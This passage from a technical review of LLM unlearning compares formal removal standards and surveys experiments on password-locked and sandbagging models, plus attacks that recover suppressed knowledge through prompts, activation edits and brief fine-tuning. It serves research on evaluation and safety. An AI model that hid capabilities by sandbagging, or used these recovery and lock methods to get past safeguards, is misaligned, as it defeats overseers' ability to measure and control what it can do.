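The formula doesn't guarantee this interpretation. Adding 5 to every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, so two models with identical outputs can have different energies. Yang and colleagues report that energy follows the progress of unlearning on a standard benchmark, which is reasonable evidence for the methods they tried. But the refusal step happens when the model runs, so someone with the weights can leave it out, and then only whatever the training removed limits what they can do.

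### Retraining equivalence

Retraining equivalence is the stricter guarantee for which Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning". Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R everything in D except F. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many different models. Yoon and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions over models, written L. If Θ′ is the unlearned model and Θ_R is a model retrained on R, *exact* unlearning requires

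L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

This is rarely achievable for large models, so they also define an approximate version:

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Dist measures the distance between two distributions, and τ is the tolerance. The definition allows several choices of Dist, provided that the comparison is always with retraining on R.

One common choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a single person's data can affect a published result. It requires that, for every set S of possible models,

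Pr[Θ′ in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ_R in S] + δ

and that the same inequality holds with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. S could be the set of models that pass some test. Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and half of all retrained models would pass. Then the chance that the unlearned model passes must lie between about 44% and 56%.

The test can be anything anyone might do with the weights, including training them on two million tokens of Rust and then giving the model a programming exam. If the guarantee holds for the weights, the unlearned model will relearn Rust about as slowly as a retrained one, so no separate relearning test is needed. Yoon and colleagues also permit distances that compare only behaviour, and Ren and colleagues define unlearning this way, as finding the output distribution closest to the retrained model's. A guarantee about outputs doesn't cover the model's behaviour after fine-tuning. Lee,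 Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model to match a never-taught model's outputs almost perfectly and found that it still relearned faster than the never-taught model.

Yoon and colleagues' main argument for their definition is that it doesn't depend on anyone's policy. "Forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the films, and somebody has to decide which. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making must choose how much ordinary chemistry to remove with it. But once a developer has specified F, the data and the training procedure determine what the model should be like afterwards. Under this definition, most attempts to make a model worse at hacking aren't machine unlearning. Yoon and colleagues say the WMDP benchmark measures capability suppression, because it doesn't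 start from a defined part of the training data.

The definition also applies to what they call derived capabilities. If training on F contributed to a general skill, the unlearned model must lose that skill to the extent that a retrained model would lack it, even if the developer wants to keep it. In their mathematics example, the owner of the worked solutions could object to the improved ability itself, so a developer who blocks the solutions but keeps the improvement hasn't unlearned the data.

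Data poisoning is a more vivid example of the same argument. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves when it is given a certain trigger. Stopping the model from reciting the planted examples is not enough if the trigger still works. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the misbehaviour.

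Yoon and colleagues argue that retraining is a distinct standard even if it is too expensive to do for each request on a frontier model. A developer who can't retrain should either name a substitute and explain what it approximates, or make a weaker claim. The substitute could be a smaller retrained model or the best checkpoint saved before F entered training. The checkpoint works well for data added in a late fine-tuning stage. It is less useful for Rust, because a developer who mixes Rust files throughout pretraining has no competent checkpoint from before they were added.

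Bogen and colleagues' point about documents and patterns raises the more basic problem that there may be no set of documents whose deletion corresponds to removing a skill. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's personal photographs in which he appears, and the model can still draw something very like him.

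They find the same difficulty in safety. The formulas of toxic molecules can be derived from high-school chemistry, so a forget set that covered only papers on poisons would remove too little, while adding all of high-school chemistry would remove far too much. A forget set for writing exploits seems even harder to draw up, since the skill relies on operating-system manuals, debugging forums and a good command of C, all of which a developer would want to keep.

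For this reason Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard," the usual description of retraining, in quotation marks. They accept that retraining removes the influence of the deleted documents, but doubt whether that is what people want when they ask for a capability to disappear. Their doubt seems justified for most requests to remove dangerous skills, because the person asking rarely cares which documents the model learned from.

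### Incapacity under elicitation

Lee and colleagues define *robust unlearning* in terms of the skill to be removed. A method takes four inputs: a trained model, a retain set of examples that show desired capabilities, a forget set of examples that show undesired ones, and some unlabelled training data. It produces a new model, which should score high on the desired capabilities and low on the undesired ones after elicitation. The forget set must demonstrate the skill but need not come from the original training data, so a few thousand newly written Rust programs would work.

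That removes the need to find every document that taught the model Rust. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that a capability may come from records nobody can identify, so a request to remove it must itself specify the target and the reference for evaluation. The difficulty is then in designing a test that covers the whole skill, since a model that fails on sorting functions may still write network code.

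For elicitation, Lee and colleagues fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set. They repeat this at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and keep the best score that any attack achieves. Writing A for the set of attacks within the budget, and adding the ceiling *c* from before, the condition is

max over a in A of [score on the skill after attack a] ≤ c

together with a minimum score on the retain set. If A contains only ordinary prompting, this reduces to absence from outputs. Fine-tuning makes it much more demanding. Taking the maximum also matters, because an average over attacks would reward a model that resisted nine poor recipes and gave way to the tenth.

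This standard matters because someone who downloads a model to write malware has no reason to stop at prompting. Lee and colleagues argue that existing unlearning methods mostly suppress capabilities that a few steps of fine-tuning bring back. A developer who has met the standard can tell potential victims roughly how much work a misuser would have to do to restore the capability.

The ceiling can't hold for every budget, though. Suppose a model that was never taught Rust solves 2% of problems after training on one million tokens and 40% after 100 million. No unlearning method should have to beat a model that never had the skill, so a ceiling of 5% makes sense for the smaller budget and is unreasonable for the larger. Lee and colleagues use as their reference an *oracle model*, trained on the same data with everything directly related to the skill filtered out. An evaluator can then replace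 the fixed ceiling with a comparison at each budget b:

score of unlearned model at b ≤ score of oracle model at b + a small margin

This standard resembles retraining equivalence, but it concerns only one skill and limits differences in one direction rather than both. The unlearned model must be no better than the oracle at recovering Rust, but it may be much worse.

Xu and colleagues offer a more general way to write such claims. An unlearned system passes if its residual ability on the target is below one threshold, its performance on retained tasks is above a second, and its unintended changes elsewhere are below a third. These conditions must hold for every route by which the target could appear, every kind of access in the evaluation, and every time the evaluator checks. The evaluator must set the thresholds beforehand, and a missing test leaves the claim unsupported even if the system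 passed all the others. The third threshold is a useful addition because a model could score well on a retain set of mathematics and history despite serious damage to its C++ skills.

### Where the standards disagree

Suppose a publisher owns 97% of the Rust text in a training set and demands its removal. A model retrained on the rest would probably resemble Marosi and Antal's filtered model, which still wrote some Rust that compiled. If the unlearned model matches that retrained model, the developer has satisfied retraining equivalence and done everything the publisher could ask. But the unlearned model can still write some Rust, so it fails the standard of incapacity under elicitation if the ceiling is set low. Yoon and colleagues accept this because they think a correctly unlearned model should know whatever it can learn from the remaining, authorised data, and a developer who wants to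 remove more is making a policy decision.

Lee and colleagues' oracle would close only part of the gap. It filters out all the Rust text, whoever owns it, but a strong model that knows many other languages might still learn Rust within a fairly small budget. In that case, even the oracle would exceed a fixed ceiling, and a developer who insisted on the ceiling would have to delete other skills too.

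Unlearning that damages a model can make the standards disagree in the opposite way. Suppose unlearning leaves a model so confused by Rust that it fails every problem, even with a manual in the prompt, and scores 3% after training that brings an oracle to 15%. The model meets the standard of incapacity under elicitation for that training budget. It fails retraining equivalence because a retrained model would do better, and Yoon and colleagues hold that unlearning should not suppress a capability the reference model has.

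A lay summary of *Distinguishable Deletion* describes the goal as an "unknown" state, in which the model's next-token probabilities on forgotten material approach a uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each would have a probability of about 0.00001. A model never trained on Rust would instead give strongly uneven probabilities to the next token of a Rust file, because it would have learned about brackets, indentation and variable names from other languages.

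Someone afraid of malware has little reason to object to this extra damage, but a customer might if it extends to reading error messages or translating Rust into C++. The damage can also harm the person whose data the developer removed, because unusually bad predictions on a text may reveal that the text was in the forget set. The MUSE benchmark tests for this by running *membership inference*, an attack that guesses whether a text was in the training data, on both the unlearned model and a retrained one. The damage may also be shallow enough for a different training recipe to undo, in which case the model didn't meet the standard of incapacity under elicitation either.

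If a model refuses to write Rust however it is prompted, and keeps refusing through any number of follow-up questions, it satisfies both absence from outputs and open refusal while users can only prompt it. If its developer then releases the weights unchanged, both standards still hold for anyone who only prompts the model, but they fail once someone fine-tunes it on fifty Rust programs. The model already failed incapacity under elicitation for any budget that included those programs. It also failed retraining equivalence, because a model retrained without Rust would have attempted the problems.

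Honesty and retraining equivalence can also conflict. A model retrained without Rust may confidently write nonsense when asked for Rust code, just as the RMU model invented facts. Yoon and colleagues concede that retrained models can give false answers because they lack the removed evidence, and regard this as an expected consequence of removal. If the retrained model does this often, an unlearned model can't both match it and refuse consistently. A developer who wants a safe product might reasonably remove the skill, train refusals on top, and stop claiming that the result resembles a retrained model.

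### The case for suppression behind an interface

A common reply is that suppression is enough when people can reach a model only through its developer's service, because they can misuse only what the service returns. Several researchers who insist on distinguishing suppression from removal accept much of this. Ren and colleagues think that data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, but that filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Bogen and colleagues go further, suggesting that suppression is often what the interested parties really care about.

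There is also some legal precedent. Bogen and colleagues describe a 2019 ruling on the "right to be forgotten" in which the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide certain results from people searching in EU member states, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying information.

Suppression also has the advantage that a provider can lift it selectively. A company could let a vetted security team use a model to find flaws in the team's own software while refusing the same requests from everyone else. Removing the skill would deny it to the security team too.

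The reply is convincing as long as the developer keeps the interface guarded, but Bogen and colleagues stress that filters are always imperfect and that no filter controls what people do with harmless-looking answers. A user who has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only one innocuous reaction explained. Changes to the service can also undo suppression. Xu and colleagues argue that tests of a single model don't establish removal across a deployed system, and they want evaluators to check again after updates. If the developer later offers fine-tuning to customers, or a thief copies the weights, the earlier output tests no longer show what people can get from the model.

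Suppression does not, however, satisfy someone who objects to the use of their data. A filter that hides the worked mathematics solutions does not help their owner if the model still performs better because it was trained on them. For that person, retraining equivalence is the relevant standard, even if the model never leaves the developer's servers. A potential victim of malware, by contrast, would accept a model that learned from the disputed data as long as nobody could make it write exploits.

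| Standard | Comparison model | Test required | Party it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence from outputs | The original model, to show that the target output has gone and other answers have not changed | New problems, reworded prompts and repeated sampling, with a compiler or other checker to grade the results | People whom the outputs could harm, while the interface stays guarded |
| Open refusal | The original model, for abilities and honesty on the retain set | Refusal rates after rewording and follow-up questions, plus a separate test of whether the skill remains | Ordinary users who might rely on an invented answer or faulty program |
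| Retraining equivalence | A model retrained without the forget set, or a stated substitute | Comparison of the two models' behaviour, derived capabilities and speed of relearning, with differences limited in both directions | Owners and subjects of the removed data |
| Incapacity under elicitation | An oracle model that never had the skill, given the same budget | The most successful of several relearning attacks within a stated budget, plus a check on retained abilities | People whom a misuser with the weights could harm |

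## Experiments with skills hidden on purpose

If an evaluator fine-tunes an unlearned model on fifty Rust programs and the model still writes no working code, either the skill is gone or the training failed to bring it out. The evaluator has no independent way to tell which. Researchers can study this problem by hiding a skill in a model themselves and checking whether a given elicitation method recovers it. The main experiments of this kind date from 2023 and 2024. Two papers from 2025 and 2026 confirm some of the results and limit others.

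### How to lock a skill behind a password

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced *password-locked models*, which do a task well when the prompt contains a particular phrase and badly when it doesn't, so the skill is present but hidden under ordinary prompts. Experimenters can measure the hidden skill by adding the password, then test how much of that performance an elicitation method recovers without it.

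Their coding experiment used 3,837 programming problems, all of which GPT-4 could solve. They built the locked model in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B-Coder, a model for writing programs, on GPT-4's solutions. This gave them a strong model.
2. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong one. Its programs were poor, but it did at least attempt the problems.
3. They collected an answer from each of the two models to a further set of problems.
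4. They trained DeepSeek-7B-Coder to give the strong model's answer when the password was in the prompt, and the weak model's answer when it wasn't.

The default password, placed at both the start and the end of the prompt, was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the training examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or a list of chess moves. This taught the model to respond to one phrase rather than to any odd sentence. 30% of the problems were kept for elicitation and 20% for the final test.

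Without the password, the finished model behaves much like the broken-code model in the Rust example.

### What a few demonstrations recover

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a competition mathematics problem, training many times on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than using four.

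MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. A letter from A to D carries at most two bits of information, and a model can memorise four such letters without changing how it answers anything else.

A model cannot learn to program from a single program, so if training on one restores the skill, the model already had it. Failure under ordinary prompting is therefore weak evidence of incapacity. The researchers made no special effort to make these models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), so the experiments don't show how well a skill would stay hidden against such prompts.

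Demonstrations from one category of mathematics also restored performance in the others. When the researchers locked a single model on both mathematics and programming, demonstrations of either one helped with the other. This held even when each domain had its own password, although the locks with separate passwords were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the amount of transfer varied by subject.

In another variant, the model learned to answer mathematics problems well when they were in English and badly when they were in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. A few correct Spanish solutions were enough to unlock good answers in Spanish, even though the data used to lock the model had contained no good Spanish answers.

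The result for single demonstrations also holds in a model ten times larger. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team fine-tune five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. ("Sandbagging" means concealing what one can do.) A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to find those two by reading transcripts, testing prompts and examining the models' internal activations, but classified only one of the five correctly. Both password-locked models came from Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning each of them on a single solution written by a stronger model raised its performance on the tasks where it had been underperforming above the level it reached with the password.

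The effect of training spread less reliably from one task to another. One locked model underperformed broadly, and training it on one graduate-level science question raised its score on a set of hacking exercises by 17 percentage points. The other underperformed only on the hacking exercises. Demonstrations of ordinary programming and general reasoning did not raise its hacking score, and only a demonstration of the exercises themselves unlocked it. Anyone who wants to avoid training a model on real attacks may therefore not be able to rely on harmless programming examples instead.

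Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on most tasks went down. The locked models had been giving wrong answers rather than refusing, so this training probably had little to remove. Earlier experiments had recovered hidden skills this way, often with training examples much closer to the test. In the Rust example, training against refusal would probably get the refusing model to write Rust again, but leave the code from the model that writes broken programs as bad as before.

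### Gains that are not hidden skill

A large gain after one demonstration can also lead to an overestimate of how much skill was hidden. On the hacking exercises, the password raised the selectively locked model's score by 13 points, but a single demonstration raised it by about 35. Most of the difference was presumably ordinary improvement, for instance in how the model approached the exercises.

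Models with no lock improved too. In tests by Taylor and colleagues, one of them gained 10 points on the graduate-level science questions, and an unmodified reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after one demonstration. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by copying the game it had seen.

The second team's training procedure may have inflated the gains slightly, because the team trained for many passes over the demonstration and kept whichever version of the model improved most on the test, which favours versions that did well by chance. Even after the team was allowed to train the models, it classified only two of the five correctly, partly because models that were hiding nothing also improved.

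Unlearned models are harder to evaluate because they have no password that would reveal how much skill they already had. If one demonstration raises a model's Rust score by 10 points, the model may have kept some of its old skill, or it may have learned from the demonstration as any competent programmer of other languages would.

### Poor demonstrations and rewards that never arrive

Demonstrations are less effective at bringing out a hidden skill when they are worse than what the model can already do. Greenblatt and colleagues repeated their experiments with answers from Llama 7B, a model of moderate ability. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often did much worse than they did with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. This is expected because the training rewards a model for reproducing the answers it is shown, including the mistakes.

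Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations can also fail to recover a hidden skill fully. In one task, the model had to explain why a piece of code was wrong. The hidden skill came from reinforcement learning and exceeded what the model could learn from the reference explanations. Fine-tuning on those references left the model well below its hidden skill level. Fine-tuning on the strong model's own explanations closed the gap, but an evaluator would not normally have those.

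A human expert who writes demonstrations may be in the same position as Llama 7B. If a model can find software flaws that no available expert can find, nobody can write a demonstration at its level, and training on an expert's work may bring out only that expert's level of skill. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, and they think their result weakens the conclusions that such tests can support.

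Reinforcement learning avoids the need for demonstrations as long as something can check the answers, as tests can for code. One version that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, *expert iteration*, works as follows:

1. The locked model writes one answer to each of 640 problems.
2. A checker gives each answer a score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The researchers keep the best 64 answers, choosing at random among ties, and fine-tune the model on them.
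4. They repeat the process with the updated model, for 50 rounds.

This recovered most of the hidden programming performance. The locked model was imitating a weak programmer that still occasionally got something right, and each round made such successes more common. The results on mathematics were worse because Pythia-1B is so bad at it that the model imitating it hardly ever produced a correct solution. A locked model made to imitate a fixed random distribution over tokens produced no good answers to reinforce.

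This method depends heavily on how often the locked model already succeeds. If it solves one problem in 20, the first round yields about 32 correct programs, half of the 64 used for training. If it solves one in 2,000, the first round has about a 73% chance of containing no correct program (0.9995⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 0.73). The 64 training examples are then failures picked at random, and fine-tuning on them teaches the model nothing useful. A model that apologises and refuses every time would be an even worse starting point.

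A little fine-tuning on answers of intermediate quality, followed by reinforcement learning, often reached high performance in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. But Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their experiments probably overstate how well reinforcement learning works. They had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, which left some useful signal in its answers, and a skill hidden another way might leave none.

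### When prompting beats training

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* gives evaluators with access to the weights a reason to try prompting before fine-tuning, although the 2024 results might suggest they can skip it. Its tests include two password-locked Mistral models and two in which *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on chosen material, had suppressed the skill. Each pair consists of a base model and an instruct model (one fine-tuned to follow instructions). The table gives accuracy without the password, in per cent.

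| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the first words of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

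Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information between positions in the text. The paper's method selects which heads to adjust by comparing their activity when the model is trying and when it is underperforming.

On the password-locked models, prompting did much better than either kind of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation over five runs of 12 points for the added weights and 17 points for full fine-tuning on the locked base model. On the circuit-broken models, prompting with five solved examples did comparatively badly and fine-tuning did better. An evaluator who relied on any one of the first four methods would have underestimated at least one model by about 14 points or more, which supports Lee and colleagues' practice of keeping the best score from any attack. Adjusting attention heads was more consistent,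 and came within about six points of the best result on every model.

These numbers conflict with those of Greenblatt and colleagues less than they seem to. The newer paper uses multiple-choice benchmarks, and the 2024 experiments also needed hundreds of demonstrations for that format. The prompts used to lock the models may matter too. The 2024 MMLU models were trained on prompts that already contained a solved example, so they had learned to answer badly in spite of it. Five examples would probably bypass a lock more easily if its training had not included such prompts.

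On multiple-choice tests, a score far below chance can reveal hidden knowledge. In the newer paper, Llama 3.3 70B scored about 6.5% on a set of mostly four-option science questions when instructed to underperform, while guessing would give about 25%. If it chose a valid option each time, it must have recognized many of the correct answers and avoided them. A low score on a programming test can't reveal hidden knowledge this way because random text already scores zero.

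### The wrapper

The speed of these recoveries suggests that the locks leave most of the original computation in place. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had looked for direct evidence of this in models small enough to analyze in detail. They built some of the models with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a network's weights, so they knew exactly what the network computed. They trained others on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar, a set of rules for building strings.

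In the main experiment with the grammar, a model learned in pretraining to count how many times a given letter, almost always a, occurred in a string. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings in which b occurred exactly once more than a. The model could get all of these right by counting the a's and adding one.

The models appeared to learn this shortcut. After fine-tuning, they did well on the new task only when the strings kept the fixed difference between a and b, and their accuracy at counting a's collapsed. But the counting skill seems to have survived. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the models could count a's again and got worse at the new task. A linear classifier could also read the number of a's from the models' internal activations.

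Jain and colleagues call the small added transformation a *wrapper*, which changes the model's output while the old skill still runs underneath. The effect was clearest when they fine-tuned at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the classifier was sometimes worse at recovering the old count, so the finding doesn't rule out that fine-tuning can alter the underlying skill.

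They also trained the models to count a's again and measured how long it took. The abstract says that a model reuses its old skill "after only a few gradient steps", but the detailed results are less dramatic:

- When pretraining had included plenty of practice with b, full performance at counting a's returned after roughly 100 to 1,000 training steps.
- When it had included very little, so that the model depended on the shortcut, the return took about 3,000 steps.
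- A comparison model, which had learned in pretraining to count b's rather than a's, took about 4,500 steps, and only at the higher learning rate.

The saving in the second case is about a third, which is good evidence that something survived, but the effect is much weaker than in the program-writing model, which a single demonstration unlocked. However, the comparison model already knew how to count a letter, so a model that had never learned to count might have taken longer.

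In another experiment, Jain and colleagues took small models that write children's stories, fine-tuned them with three different recipes to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, the most informative recipe had reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
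|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists got them back sooner, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The exact gaps deserve little weight, because nearly all of the experiment's percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on a small number of stories. Still, all six models with suppressed twists were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 steps.

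### Locks that go deeper

If fine-tuning usually adds only a thin wrapper, a password lock made by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in a toy setting. They trained small networks to apply several functions in a row, drawn from a set of 32 simple functions that each turn four digits into four other digits. The weak behaviour was to leave the digits unchanged for 16 of the 32 functions. Some networks learned all the functions first and then acquired the lock through fine-tuning, while others trained on the locked data from the start.

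The networks locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent as those locked by fine-tuning. Among the fine-tuned networks, those with more locking data were harder to unlock. All of them eventually unlocked with a small number of demonstrations. However, the networks had only 18 million parameters, and the researchers lacked the computing power to repeat the comparison with realistic models.

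In a control experiment, fine-tuning the locked models on the weak model's own bad answers slightly raised their performance on two of the four main tasks, which is another sign that the locks are fragile. In the toy setting, this happened only in networks locked by fine-tuning, although the researchers call that result preliminary. Some of the recovery in the main experiments may therefore come from training that disturbs the lock rather than from the content of the demonstrations. The effect was small compared with the gains from good demonstrations, so it can't account for most of them.

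A more basic difference from unlearning is that password-locking deliberately preserves the skill. For every problem, the locking data contain one good answer with the password and one bad answer without it, so training keeps reinforcing the skill. A serious attempt at unlearning includes no such training and tries to damage what the skill depends on. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained the strong model specifically for the task, which may have made good answers easier to elicit than in other models. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that skills may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform for other reasons.

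The experiments are therefore better at showing that an elicitation method is weak than that it is strong. If a method can't recover programming from a locked model, its failure on an unlearned model is very weak evidence that the skill is gone. If it does recover programming from a locked model, it has passed a fairly easy test and could still miss a skill that unlearning had hidden more thoroughly. Before relying on a negative result, a developer can run this check by locking a copy of the original model on the same skill and giving it the same elicitation budget as the unlearned one.

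## Tests on models that have been through unlearning

To test how much an unlearned model has kept of what its developer tried to remove, researchers reword questions, change the answer format, measure or alter the model's internal activations, or train the model further. Nearly all of these tests concern facts. Many use WMDP's multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%. Others use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 authors who are invented, so researchers must first fine-tune the model on them.

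Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried all of these approaches on the same models. The results are two years old but still useful for comparing the tests. The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent after RMU, which disturbs activations on forget-set text; after NPO (negative preference optimisation), a gentler relative of gradient ascent; and after ordinary refusal training.

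| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from the most informative layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimised text in front of the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Training on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
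| Training on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning has much the same weaknesses as refusal training. NPO resisted best, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general academic test, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. The results for RMU depended on the test. Reading answers from the model's layers recovered almost nothing, but training on ten examples from outside the forget set brought back nearly everything.

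### New wording and new answer formats

Rewording the question is the easiest test to run because it needs no access to the weights. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried it on eight unlearning methods. They turned WMDP biology questions into conversations and poems, translated them, replaced technical terms with variables, and put irrelevant filler text in front of them. Only ELM clearly failed. With Hindi filler, its accuracy rose from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The other seven methods showed no comparable gain, but four of them had also lost general ability, so the resistance of those four may partly reflect damage.

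The format of a model's answers can distort these results. The RMU model replied with the required single letter only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those replies were correct. An evaluator who counted every other reply as wrong would give the model a score of 16%. A prompt that got it to always reply with a letter would raise the score to about 31%, even if every additional reply were a guess. Jang and colleagues think formatting explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge better than real retrieval does.

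Changing the language is a more informative test, because developers often unlearn in English and deploy everywhere. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. After being trained on the facts in English, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the authors to be unlearned. Training it in English to say that it didn't know the answers cut that score by 90 points. The same training in Chinese cut the English score by only 7 points, and in German by 17. A developer who tested the Chinese-trained model only in Chinese would therefore miss nearly all of the knowledge it retained.

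The optimised text in the table above comes from a search algorithm that adjusts a string of 100 tokens until the model answers a few sample questions correctly. Łucki and colleagues used six questions, and the resulting string worked on the rest of the test. An earlier version of the algorithm had failed against RMU, so one failed search is weak evidence that no effective prompt exists. The search requires access to the weights, but anyone can reuse the string afterwards. Some of the most effective strings restored the model's multiple-choice accuracy without restoring its ability to hold a conversation.

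### Measurements and repairs inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the correct answer to a question, from a model's internal activations. The *logit lens* converts activations partway through the network into token predictions, as if the network ended there. Both find very little in a model treated with RMU. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studies methods related to RMU, explains that the logit lens depends on activations still corresponding to words in the vocabulary, and that these methods deliberately disturb that correspondence. Five training examples brought the RMU model back to 62.4%, so the failure of these techniques to find the knowledge doesn't mean that it was gone.

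Researchers can learn more by changing a model's activations and observing the effect. Łucki and colleagues compared the original and unlearned models on forget-set questions and calculated the average difference in their activations at each layer. Removing that difference while the RMU model ran raised its accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original's, without changing any weights. Deleting 0.9% of the weights, chosen because they mattered for the forget set but not for general questions, raised accuracy to 54.0%. Deleting weights is unlikely to teach a model biology, so most of the knowledge behind those answers must have been in the weights that remained.

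Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that unlearning changes. Each layer of a language model contains a block that researchers often treat as a store of facts. The block holds many *value vectors*, and for each input it calculates a coefficient that sets how strongly each vector contributes to the output. Hong and colleagues made two 7-billion-parameter models unlearn well-known concepts. They then put parts of the original models back, and measured the effect by

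recovery score = 1 − (error after restoring the part ÷ error before)

where the error is the difference between the unlearned model's next-token scores and the original's. A score of 1 means full recovery. Restoring the value vectors gave less than 0.001. Restoring only the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave over 0.9. The unlearned models' own value vectors were still in place when the coefficients brought back most of the answers, which suggests that those vectors still held the facts and that unlearning had changed how the models drew on them.

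This test may overstate how much was left. The restored coefficients come from running the original model on the same question, so they carry some of that model's computation into the unlearned one. If enough of them are restored, the original model is in effect answering the question. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also found evidence that knowledge remained, without transplanting anything from the original model. It estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answers. After most unlearning methods, the neurons that had raised an answer's probability still largely did so, while other neurons had begun to lower it.

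Xiang and colleagues found a way to alter the activations without using the forgotten facts. They made a second copy of the model unlearn authors whom the first was supposed to remember, and recorded how its activations changed. They then reversed that change in the first copy, which had unlearned the original targets. This recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma 2 9B, while random changes of the same size recovered much less. A change calculated from questions about some invented authors can hardly contain the titles of other authors' books, so the recovered answers must have come from the weights. The percentages are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention by how well it worked on the forgotten facts. Their main unlearning method trained the model to say "I don't know", which is close to refusal, but they saw the same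 pattern with gradient ascent and NPO.

Even a successful probe falls well short of showing that a model still has a skill. Suppose a probe could detect, from an unlearned model's activations, whether a Rust function breaks the language's memory rules. The model would then contain some information about what correct Rust looks like. To write a program, it would also have to use that information at the right moments over hundreds of tokens, while keeping track of what it had already written. A model could have the information without being able to do this. The probe also learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model.

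A change in the model's own behaviour is better evidence. For example, Jain and colleagues removed a few neurons and their model started counting letters again. If altering an unlearned model's activations led it to write Rust that compiled and passed tests on new problems, that would be good evidence that the skill had survived, because the model would have carried out the whole procedure.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

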